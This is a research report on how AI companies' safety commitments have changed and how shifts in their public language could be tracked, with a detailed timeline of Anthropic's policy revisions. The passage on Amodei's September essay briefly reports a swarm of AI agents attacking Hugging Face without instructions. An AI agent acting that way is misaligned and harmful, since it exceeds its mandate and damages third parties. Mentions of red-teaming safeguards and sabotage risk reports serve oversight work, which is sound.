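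These scores measure how much a framework promises at one time, so they show a change only when someone scores two versions of it. Stelling and colleagues could compare versions for only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. The researchers concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no changelog.

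Zhu's coding guide draws on the earlier study's list of changes. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, then removed the reference to outsiders. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The two studies share some examples, so Zhu's is not an entirely independent confirmation of the earlier one.

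A company's overall score can rise while one of its most important promises gets weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Index praised the greater detail in Meta's new framework, but it also listed Meta among the companies that had backed away from promises to pause.

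### Promises to pause

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approach specified danger levels. This is the most specific claim in the three assessments about which way commitments are changing, and it concerns one of the most demanding promises a developer can make.

The finding comes from expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute compiled evidence on each company and sent it to seven reviewers, who each graded the areas they knew best. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The published comments on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also come from a single reviewer. The reviewers assigned their own grades, but for safety frameworks the Index used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues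 did their work, so the two assessments overlap.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panel's reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns could influence how severely they grade, but anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by reading the old and new versions.

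The passages Zhu quotes support the finding most clearly for Anthropic. In the first version of its policy, the company committed to "pause the scaling" of models whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures in time. In version 2.0, it said instead that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In version 3.0, it promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has one.

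The quoted passages for the other companies are less direct. Meta's change concerns the release of a model, whereas a pause would stop its development. OpenAI's change concerns which safeguards it requires when a competitor has weaker ones. None of Zhu's published examples from Google DeepMind is a pause pledge, so the claim that the company "voided" one depends more on the reviewer's reading.

Companies' public statements about pausing have moved the other way. The Index reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Someone who tracked only how favourably these companies spoke about a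 pause would have concluded that their commitment was growing, in the same year that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone.

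## How can shifts in wider public language be measured and tracked?

Zhu could compare frameworks promise by promise because each new version replaces an old one. Most of what a company says about safety has no earlier version to compare. For example, an executive who gives one interview in March and another in September answers different questions in each. Web pages and mission statements do have earlier versions, but companies rarely number them.

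A researcher also has to choose what to measure, because a company can talk about safety more often while promising less, or keep using the word while changing what it means by it. The methods below require increasing amounts of judgement, from comparing saved web pages, which needs little, to close reading. Researchers have tried several of them on AI companies' texts, but not to test whether a company's language changes before its safety framework does.

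### Comparing saved copies of a page

The simplest method is to save a page at regular intervals and have a program mark what changed. For example, an earlier copy of METR's running list lists eleven frameworks and names Nvidia among the companies that have yet to publish one. A later copy includes Nvidia's framework as the twelfth, and the entries for OpenAI and xAI no longer have the labels "Beta" and "Draft". Someone who saw only the later copy would not know about these changes.

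The method also works on small details that a company would never announce. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines a decade of OpenAI's public writing and uses the Internet Archive to check how the company labelled its articles. OpenAI first filed a 2023 article, "Planning for AGI and beyond", under "Safety & Alignment", but later under "Safety" alone. Wilfley and colleagues treat such labels as a sign of how OpenAI wants the public to see its work. That may be right, but OpenAI could also have changed the label just to reduce the number of menu headings on its website, and the archived pages can't show the reason.

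Dating changes is a bigger problem. If an archive holds only two copies of a page, from 1 March and 1 June, the company could have changed it on any day in between. If the company also weakened its framework in mid-April, nobody could tell whether the page changed six weeks before the framework or six weeks after it.

Zhu considers a collection of privacy policies the closest precedent for this kind of work. Amos and Mayer (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, gathered 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering over two decades. *More Data Types More Problems*, a 2023 analysis of the same collection, reports an average of only 8.4 saved copies per site. That is enough to follow broad trends over many years, but rarely enough to identify the month a policy changed.

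### Counting words

Counting how often a company uses a word takes a few lines of code and works on any text, including interview transcripts. The count has to allow for length:

uses per thousand words = 1,000 × uses / total words

Amos and Mayer found that privacy policies doubled in length over twenty years, so the raw count of almost any common word in them would have risen.

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted together, and added up the uses in each year. These are some of their totals for the website articles:

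| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

They describe the rise of "safety" in 2023 and 2024 as five-fold, but their own table shows a larger increase, to six times the 2022 figure in 2023 and almost eleven times in 2024. These are raw totals, so they could have risen because OpenAI published more words, even if it was no more preoccupied with safety. But "alignment", which refers to making models pursue the goals people intend, became less common after 2022, so increased publishing probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

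The last column could also mislead. Average monthly uses of "safety" fell only from about 57 to about 46 in 2025, and the total for the year roughly halved mostly because the study stopped in July. The 121 uses in 2019 include some mentions of Safety Gym, a research platform OpenAI launched that year.

The researchers collected the articles near the end of the period, apart from some spot checks in the Internet Archive, so the counts for early years could miss anything OpenAI had since deleted or reworded. A tracker that saved each article on the day it appeared would avoid this.

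Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", meaning it uses ethical language for its reputation without accepting real constraints. Part of their evidence is that only 16 of the 424 website articles contain the word "ethics" or a variant of it. The counts alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because a company could follow strict ethical rules and call them safety rules. The researchers leave the comparison between OpenAI's words and its technical practices to later work.

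In their figures, OpenAI's uses of "safety" peaked in 2024, so the yearly totals gave no warning of the framework it issued in April 2025, which loosened nearly every existing commitment it changed. This is evidence against the theory that a company talks less about safety before it loosens its rules. But it is a single case, and yearly totals can't show what happened in the last few months before the revision.

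### Counting firm and tentative verbs

A slightly better approach is to count the words that show how firmly a company speaks. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists for analysing companies' annual reports. One list contains strong modal words, such as "must" and "will", and another contains weak ones, such as "may", "might" and "could". A program can calculate what share of the modal verbs in a text are strong.

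Suppose a company rewrites its safety page. Text A is the old page and text B is the new one.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 200 | 300 |
| Uses of "safety" | 6 | 12 |
| "Safety" per thousand words | 30 | 40 |
| Uses of "will" | 5 | 1 |
| Uses of "may" | 1 | 6 |
| Binding share of modal verbs | 5 of 6, or 83% | 1 of 7, or 14% |

On the new page, the company has mostly replaced statements of what it will do with statements of what it may do. Using only the first measure, the frequency of "safety", would miss this change and make the company look more concerned with safety, because the word appears a third more often for the same amount of text.

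Modal verbs can also be misleading. "AI will transform medicine" is a prediction rather than a commitment. "Staff may not release a model without approval" is a strict rule, although a program would score "may" as weak. "We test every model before release" is a firm commitment, but the program would ignore it because it has no modal verb. Negation is also a problem in privacy policies, because a policy that says a site does not collect location data still contains the words "location data". *More Data Types More Problems* describes a cleaning step that filters sentences containing negation.

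A researcher can fix some of this by counting only verbs whose subject is the company and whose object is a safety practice. But that leaves fewer verbs to count, and short texts have few to begin with. One more "may" in text A would have lowered its binding share from 83 to 71 per cent.

People hedge more in conversation than in policy documents, so if an executive starts giving more interviews, the company's language will look softer on average even if nobody there has changed their mind. A tracker should therefore compare interviews with earlier interviews and web pages with earlier web pages.

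### Following what a word means

In the OpenAI counts above, "policy" is almost as common in 2024 as in 2017, but its usual meaning changed. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, a policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action. OpenAI's 2017 articles are full of phrases from this field, such as "policy gradient" and "train policy". By 2023 and 2024, the common phrases were "usage policy", "safety policy" and "policy proposals", which are about how people should govern the software.

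To find changes like this, Wilfley and colleagues extracted the significant two- and three-word phrases from OpenAI's texts. They used a language model to turn each phrase into a long list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. Another program then grouped phrases with similar numbers, and the researchers read and labeled each group.

The use of "safety" also drifted, though less sharply. In 2019 the typical phrases were about experiments. Between 2020 and 2022 OpenAI wrote about a "safety bounty" and a "safety incident", and in 2023 and 2024 about "safety risk" and its safety and security committee. By mid-2025 the phrases had become procedural, such as "safety check" and "safety testing".

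This kind of drift could matter a great deal for early warning. A company might gradually stop using "safety" to mean preventing its models from helping someone build a biological weapon, and start using it to mean removing offensive images. Both are worthwhile, but most commitments in a safety framework concern the first. Counting how often the word appears would not detect this change, and tracking the share of firm verbs might not either.

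However, the method needs a lot of text. A company that publishes a dozen safety articles a year won't produce enough to distinguish a real change from chance, and the patterns in OpenAI's texts took years to emerge. The method is better suited to explaining what a company now means by "safety" than to warning that a rule will change next quarter. Some changes in vocabulary also just follow events. For example, a company that sets up a safety committee will start writing about it.

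### Coding by people or language models

An executive can complain that outside testing is slow without using the word "safety" or any modal verb. None of the counts would include that remark, but anyone reading the transcript would see that she was criticizing one of her company's own rules.

To catch remarks like this, coders answer fixed questions about each passage. They record whether the speaker commits the company to anything, whether the statement is firmer or looser than the company's last one on the same subject, and whether it criticizes an existing rule and on what grounds. Complaints about competitors and complaints about faulty tests should have separate codes.

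People code text slowly, and two coders will often disagree. Language models are fast and cheap, but their consistency can be misleading, as Zhu found with framework texts. The three repeat runs of Claude largely agreed with one another about whether a company had announced a change (alpha of 0.86). They agreed less well with the codes Zhu had settled on by then (0.69 to 0.71), because they used the label "partly announced" much more often. A fourth run would not have exposed this difference. Zhu also cites research showing that such models' accuracy varies by task, so a model that codes policy documents well may still misjudge an interview.

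It is easy to check whether a model has invented a quotation. Zhu ran 2,130 automatic checks to confirm that every quoted passage appeared in the source, but these checks can't show whether the model understood the passages.

Hindsight is harder to deal with because coders may already know which promises a company later dropped. Researchers can hide names and dates from human coders, but a distinctive remark may still identify the speaker. A language model may have learned the outcome from its training data, and it may still recognize a famous interview when the date is hidden. It is therefore safer to code remarks as they appear than to code them later.

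### Close reading

Discourse analysis looks at how a text presents the world, including who it treats as an authority and what it leaves out. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, applied it to 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each company, and removed duplicates and irrelevant pages. The final set contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research documents.

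The first author read a sample and drafted a list of codes. She and the second author refined it, tested it on five more documents per company, and repeated the process twice. The first author then coded everything. Some codes described the content of a passage, such as "Developer Responsibility", and others described how the company made its case, such as "Cautious Innovation".

They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would be held responsible for actual harm. The companies called for regulation but asked for it to be limited. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three often compared AI to industries with strict safety regimes, such as aviation and nuclear power.

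The companies regularly describe safety as something that can't be settled in advance. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and Anthropic described its approach as "still evolving". A company might well write this way to prepare readers for a looser rule, but it might also be about to tighten a rule, or simply be describing a new technology accurately. All three companies used such language in documents collected at one time, so its presence doesn't help identify which companies are about to weaken their commitments.

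De and colleagues recommend tracking corporate safety language over time, which their own study was not designed to do. Their sample would be difficult to use as a baseline because a search engine will return different pages next year even if the companies' language stays the same. They also excluded statements by individuals and outsiders, which leaves out interviews where an executive might first question a rule. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, and their description of the method does not include how often the two coders agreed.

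Close reading is probably most useful at the start of a tracking project. A researcher who has read De and colleagues knows to record whether a company names anyone answerable for harm, which someone compiling a list of modal verbs would be unlikely to consider.

### What a workable tracker needs

A tracker for AI companies could be far smaller than the privacy-policy collection. Five developers with ten or so important pages each would give it about fifty pages to save, plus a stream of articles, speeches and interviews. The list should be fixed before tracking starts, so that nobody adds a page because it has just produced an interesting edit. For each company it might contain:

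- the mission statement and any charter or statement of principles
- the main safety page and the page that hosts the framework
- new articles in the policy and safety sections of the website
- testimony, responses to government consultations, and legal filings
- transcripts of public remarks by a few named people, such as the chief executive, the chief scientist and the head of safety

Saving the pages once a day would be enough, since a useful warning would have to come weeks or months ahead. This costs very little and avoids relying on the company to keep old versions. For example, the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it publishes them. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's account of the changes against the earlier texts.

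The tracker should compute a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so comparing hashes shows when a company has replaced a document without renaming it. Zhu stored a hash with every framework file. If the tracker publishes each hash on the day it saves the file, it can't quietly alter its own records later. For web pages, the program should extract the main text and hash only that, because a rotating banner would otherwise change the hash every day.

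**Speaker and audience.** A tracker needs to record who made each statement, who it was for, and whether it was scripted. Companies use different language for different audiences. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of the word "ethics" in 17 per cent of OpenAI's 180 research publications but in only 4 per cent of its website articles. Outside co-authors may also influence the wording, since two of the three publications that used the word most had them. If a tracker pooled all these texts, a month with several research papers would look like a change in the company's attitude.

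A codebook's questions and coding rules have to stay the same, or a change in the coding will look like a change in the company. The tracker should test them on old material first. Zhu froze the first version of the framework codebook and had to issue a second the next day, because the first round of coding had raised six questions that the rules did not answer. When a rule has to change, the tracker should number the new version and recode the older statements under it.

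To check reliability, at least two people should code the same sample separately and publish how often they agree. One of them should have no stake in the result. Companies should also be able to challenge an entry. Zhu, for example, keeps a public list of errors and has promised to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong.

The tracker has to record firmer statements, looser ones, and periods in which nothing changed, because the base rate of changes can't be calculated without those periods. It should also record any reason the company gave for a change, which Stelling and colleagues suggest could help outsiders tell whether the company was learning or retreating from its commitments.

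An entry might record that on 14 May a chief executive, speaking unscripted on a podcast for investors, called outside testing slow. It would also note that this was less firm than her previous statement on the subject and that she gave competition as the reason. The coder would write the entry in May, before anyone knew whether the company would change its rule on outside testing.

Amos and Mayer used such an archive to compare the words in privacy policies with earlier measurements of how websites tracked their visitors, and found that the policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. A similar study of AI companies would compare their statements about testing with records of the tests they ran, although those records are much harder to obtain.

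### Existing trackers

No existing tracker does all of this. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, notes that a civil society "Seoul Commitment Tracker" appeared after that deadline. The Midas Project (2025) announced its findings in a press release under a headline claiming that AI companies had fallen short on their safety promises.

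The same organization runs Watchtower, which Gallagher describes as a record of both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Of the existing trackers, it is the closest to a record of weakening commitments, and it includes edits that companies never announced. Watchtower also publishes longer analyses of individual cases, in which the Midas Project explains why it thinks a company has broken or evaded a rule. Zhu notes that Watchtower documents these edits without defining a measure or reporting how reliable its judgements are. Researchers can therefore use it to find examples, but not to calculate the rate at which companies loosen their language.

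Open Terms Archive, by contrast, automates nearly all of the work. Since 11 November 2025, its generative-AI collection has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, so it can date an edit to within hours. The collection focuses on how companies regulate the use of their products, so it is more likely to catch a new rule about what customers may do with a chatbot than a reworded mission statement.

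| Tracker | Coverage | Method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Changes to AI companies' safety policies, and violations of them | A log of edits, with written analyses of some cases | No defined measure or reliability figures |
| Seoul Tracker | The sixteen original signatories | An assessment of whether each kept its promise to publish a framework | Little on language outside frameworks |
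| Open Terms Archive | 56 documents from 12 generative-AI services | Automatic checks twice a day | No coding of whether a change binds the company more or less |
| METR's list | Twelve published frameworks | Links to each company's document | No comparison of versions |

None of the four seems to cover interviews, speeches or testimony. Even combined, they would leave out the statements that executives can change most easily, which are the most likely to soften first if changes in language come before changes in policy.

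Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's index don't fill this gap either, because they don't record when each company began to talk differently.

### Whether tracking discourages firm promises

Publicizing every retreat from a safety commitment could lead companies to promise less. Suppose one company makes ten specific promises and breaks two, while a second makes none. A public list of broken promises would show two entries for the first company and none for the second, even though the first is probably more careful. Lawyers at a third company could then use "may" instead of "will" throughout its commitments to keep it off the list.

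People who follow these policies have suggested that a tracker list desirable practices, such as outside testing, instead of broken promises. For each practice, it would show whether a company has made no promise, made one, or kept it. A company that makes a promise would then look better than one that stays silent. The tracker would also have to grade how firm each promise is, or "we may consider outside testing" would earn the same credit as "we will have outsiders test every model".

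This design only partly solves the problem. A company that withdraws a promise will still attract more criticism than one that never made it, because reporters write about reversals. Some observers also doubt that promises deserve this much attention, since most are vague enough for a company to keep them while behaving unsafely.

The limited evidence so far doesn't suggest that tracking has stopped companies from making promises. Of the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted, 151 appeared in versions issued from April 2025 onwards, after the Seoul Tracker had begun publicly assessing companies. But new legal duties arrived in the same period and may have prompted many of these commitments, and the count includes statements worded as weakly as "may". Legal penalties probably deter companies from making promises more than bad publicity does, as Anthropic's thinner compliance document for California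 suggests.

Without tracking, a company can drop a promise unnoticed. Making a promise then carries no risk, and a company that intends to keep its word has no way to distinguish itself from one that doesn't.

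## What came before Anthropic's policy changes?

Anthropic is the easiest developer to study for early signals, because it had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026 and keeps a dated list of them. The company loosened several of its most demanding promises between 2024 and early 2026, but slowed its own work in November 2026, a step it described as voluntary.

| Date | Event | Kind | Direction |
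|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 takes effect, with a promise to pause if safety work falls behind | Framework text | Starting point |
| September 2023 to October 2024 | Anthropic misses four of its own testing requirements | Conduct | Looser |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 relaxes testing rules and rewords a promise to pause | Framework text | Looser |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic reportedly takes its White House commitments off its website | Public language | Looser |
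| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 adds danger thresholds but drops a promise to define some tests in advance | Framework text | Mixed |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows a security standard | Framework text | Looser |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, and a spokesperson defends the policy | Conduct and public language | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Anthropic says it is getting harder to rule out one danger threshold, and promises extra risk reports | Public language | Mixed |
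| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for California law | Framework text | New document |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the unilateral promise to hold models back | Framework text | Looser |
| April to July 2026 | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 make smaller edits | Framework text | Mixed |
| September 2026 | The chief executive calls for slower progress | Public language | Tighter |
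| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay and a waiting period | Conduct | Tighter |

### Missed requirements before version 2.0

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four cases in which it had not fully met the letter of the requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing how well a model works on its own. Some tests left out standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. In one area of risk, the tests did not establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that the policy required.

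Version 2.0 changed three of these rules, and the same conduct would probably have complied with the new versions. It extended the interval from three months to six, stopped specifying tests in advance, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin.

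Normalization of deviance predicts that lapses will come before a policy revision, but learning from experience could produce the same order, and these lapses were small. Anthropic disclosed them in the same announcement as the new version, so only someone inside the company could have used them to predict the revision.

### The promise to pause

The longest apparent lead time between a warning sign and a policy change at Anthropic also starts with version 2.0. In that version, the company replaced a promise to "pause the scaling" of its models with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". None of the eleven headings in the version's changelog entry covers this change. Sixteen months later, in version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its promise to hold models back regardless of what competitors did. Someone who compared the old and new texts closely in October 2024 might have correctly concluded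 that Anthropic was becoming less willing to stop.

However, the earlier change was itself an edit to the framework, so it may be evidence that one weakening can precede another, but not that public language changes first. The broader promise also remained in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), issued seven months after the edit, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A reader in 2025 could reasonably have taken the edit as a change to one procedure.

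The gap is also too long for the formula given earlier, which requires a prediction to come true within twelve months. Under that formula, the October 2024 edit counts as a false alarm for the loss of the unilateral promise.

Predicting that Anthropic would loosen something in its policy within twelve months would have been too easy, because that prediction would have been correct on every day from mid-October 2023 until version 3.0.

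The White House commitments show how such a match can misleadingly suggest an early warning. Press reports in early 2025 said that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023. The change of US administration that January offers a simpler explanation for the removal than Version 2.1, which followed on 31 March, and nothing in that revision suggests a connection. Anthropic also didn't withdraw the commitments merely by removing them from its website.

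### Two changes shortly before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections at each higher level. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not have to decide what counted as the next danger while already building towards it. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1 of the policy and disclosed the change in the changelog, explaining that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The shorter note on its website omits the promise but includes its replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards.

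Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and now it excluded all state-compromised insiders and any other sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the biological danger in question required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. Version 2.2 did not cancel the insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks included in Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024.

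Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out that the company had reached ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching the next level, and that the current policy had none.

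Lovely was right about what the 2023 policy promised, but Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks before the release. Anthropic therefore probably did not breach its policy, but it weakened the policy and then did something the old rule would have barred. The distinction matters less to someone who had relied on the promise, because Anthropic withdrew it before it would have required anything of the company.

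Both edits fit the idea that a company revises a rule when it expects the rule to become a burden. Anthropic must have known in March and May that a more capable model was coming. If so, the approaching release was a better warning than anything the company said, although only employees could have known its exact date.

Anthropic publicly disputed Lovely's suggestion that it could update its commitments at any time. Its spokesperson described a "defined process" for changes, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee it independently. Lovely noted that the Trust appeared to be behind schedule in appointing directors. According to TIME, it was to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

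### What Anthropic said before version 3.0

Karnofsky's year-long internal push for the new approach suggests that he was arguing against unilateral promises at Anthropic by early 2025. A few months later, the spokesperson defended the old policy. One spokesperson's reply is weak evidence of what executives said in general that year, but it does show that Anthropic could defend a policy in public while senior staff argued internally for replacing it.

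The company's technical documents contained a more useful signal. The 2025 policy required extra safeguards for any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. On 10 February 2026, it repeated the point about Claude Opus 4.6 and said that ruling out the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the system that tied required safeguards to thresholds.

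This statement has the best claim of any public statement in the sequence to be a leading indicator. Anthropic made it about the old rule while that rule was still in force. It also appeared in the interpretation of an unclear test result, where one might expect competitive pressure to show first.

The February note foreshadowed only part of the change. Anthropic complained about measurement, and version 3.0 did abandon thresholds that the company found hard to measure. But version 3.0 also dropped the promise to hold models back regardless of what competitors did, and readers had little reason to expect that because the note contains no argument about competitors.

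Anthropic also took on extra work alongside the complaint. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who tracked only how firmly the company described its results would have recorded a loosening and missed the new commitment.

Another possible signal is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, about two months before version 3.0. Gallagher sees it as a thinner set of legally enforceable promises. Anthropic says it uses separate documents for legal requirements so that its voluntary policy can focus on the measures it considers most central. Both could be true. If California's law covers only the compliance document, Anthropic could rewrite the voluntary policy without having to justify a material change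 under that law. That would have made the February rewrite easier, but it doesn't mean Anthropic separated the documents for that reason.

The two documents also have different rules on notice. Zhu found that the compliance framework promises an explanation of any material update within thirty days, in nearly the same words as the statute. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its voluntary policy on or before the date it takes effect. The voluntary policy therefore gives readers earlier notice, but Anthropic can still publish a weaker version on the day it takes effect.

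### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a company that stops by itself may not reduce it. If careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan made the same argument when he spoke to TIME about competitors, but he was explaining a decision the company had already made, so his remark is not a leading indicator.

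Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.0 therefore removed a promise before it had forced the company to stop. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was escaping an immediate burden, but it fits the idea that companies keep strict rules only while they are easy to follow.

Three conditional commitments replaced the old promise:

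- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes its lead is gone.
- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
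- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

The first condition may rarely hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via WPXI, 2026) that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with such a short lead will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. The second condition depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless developer prevents it from applying. The new text still allows Anthropic to pause but seldom requires it to.

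Critics also dispute the assumption that the world is safer when Anthropic stays at the front. Amodei defends staying there as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to the top is also racing towards superintelligence, and encourages others to do both. He considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading its practices justifies encouraging the race to superintelligence.

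Amodei (2026) accepts part of this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The disagreement is about how much other companies copy Anthropic's safeguards and how much they speed up because of it. The collective-action argument for dropping the promise is strong if they mostly copy the safeguards, but if they mostly speed up, a pause by Anthropic alone would do more good than the company says it would.

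### Later edits to the policy

The versions after 3.0 made smaller changes, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it had removed material from a public report. But it also allowed the company to share the complete report with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

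The most important of these edits concerned automated AI research. Both new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation, so that further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, if a combined measure of computing and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9), because two years of progress would fit into one.

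Anthropic clarified this threshold twice. In version 3.1, it specified that doubling referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if that progress were still far faster than it would be without AI tools. Both times, the company chose the reading that a model is less likely to meet. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this has been difficult to define.

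That may be a fair account of an awkward definition. Anthropic also disclosed the edits, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold first among the changes to the policy since the previous report. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic had last narrowed the threshold on 8 July, so it loosened its framework slightly about two months before its chief executive wrote more urgently about the same danger, whereas someone waiting for softer language would have expected the opposite.

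Anthropic's progress is easier to follow on its safety roadmap, a list of goals it introduced with version 3.0. The company says these goals are "not hard commitments", but it publishes target dates and keeps an archive of goals it has met or changed. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic did the work despite the weaker wording, although it also assessed the result itself.

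### From a firmer essay to a training delay

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he said this did not mean halting training. He cited the faster progress and the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. He thought that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, without waiting for competitors.

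Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Hermle and Leicht's argument that investors won't tolerate costly safety commitments would predict looser behaviour after that. Eleven days later, Amodei announced several steps in the other direction:

- **Training.** Anthropic would postpone the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then.
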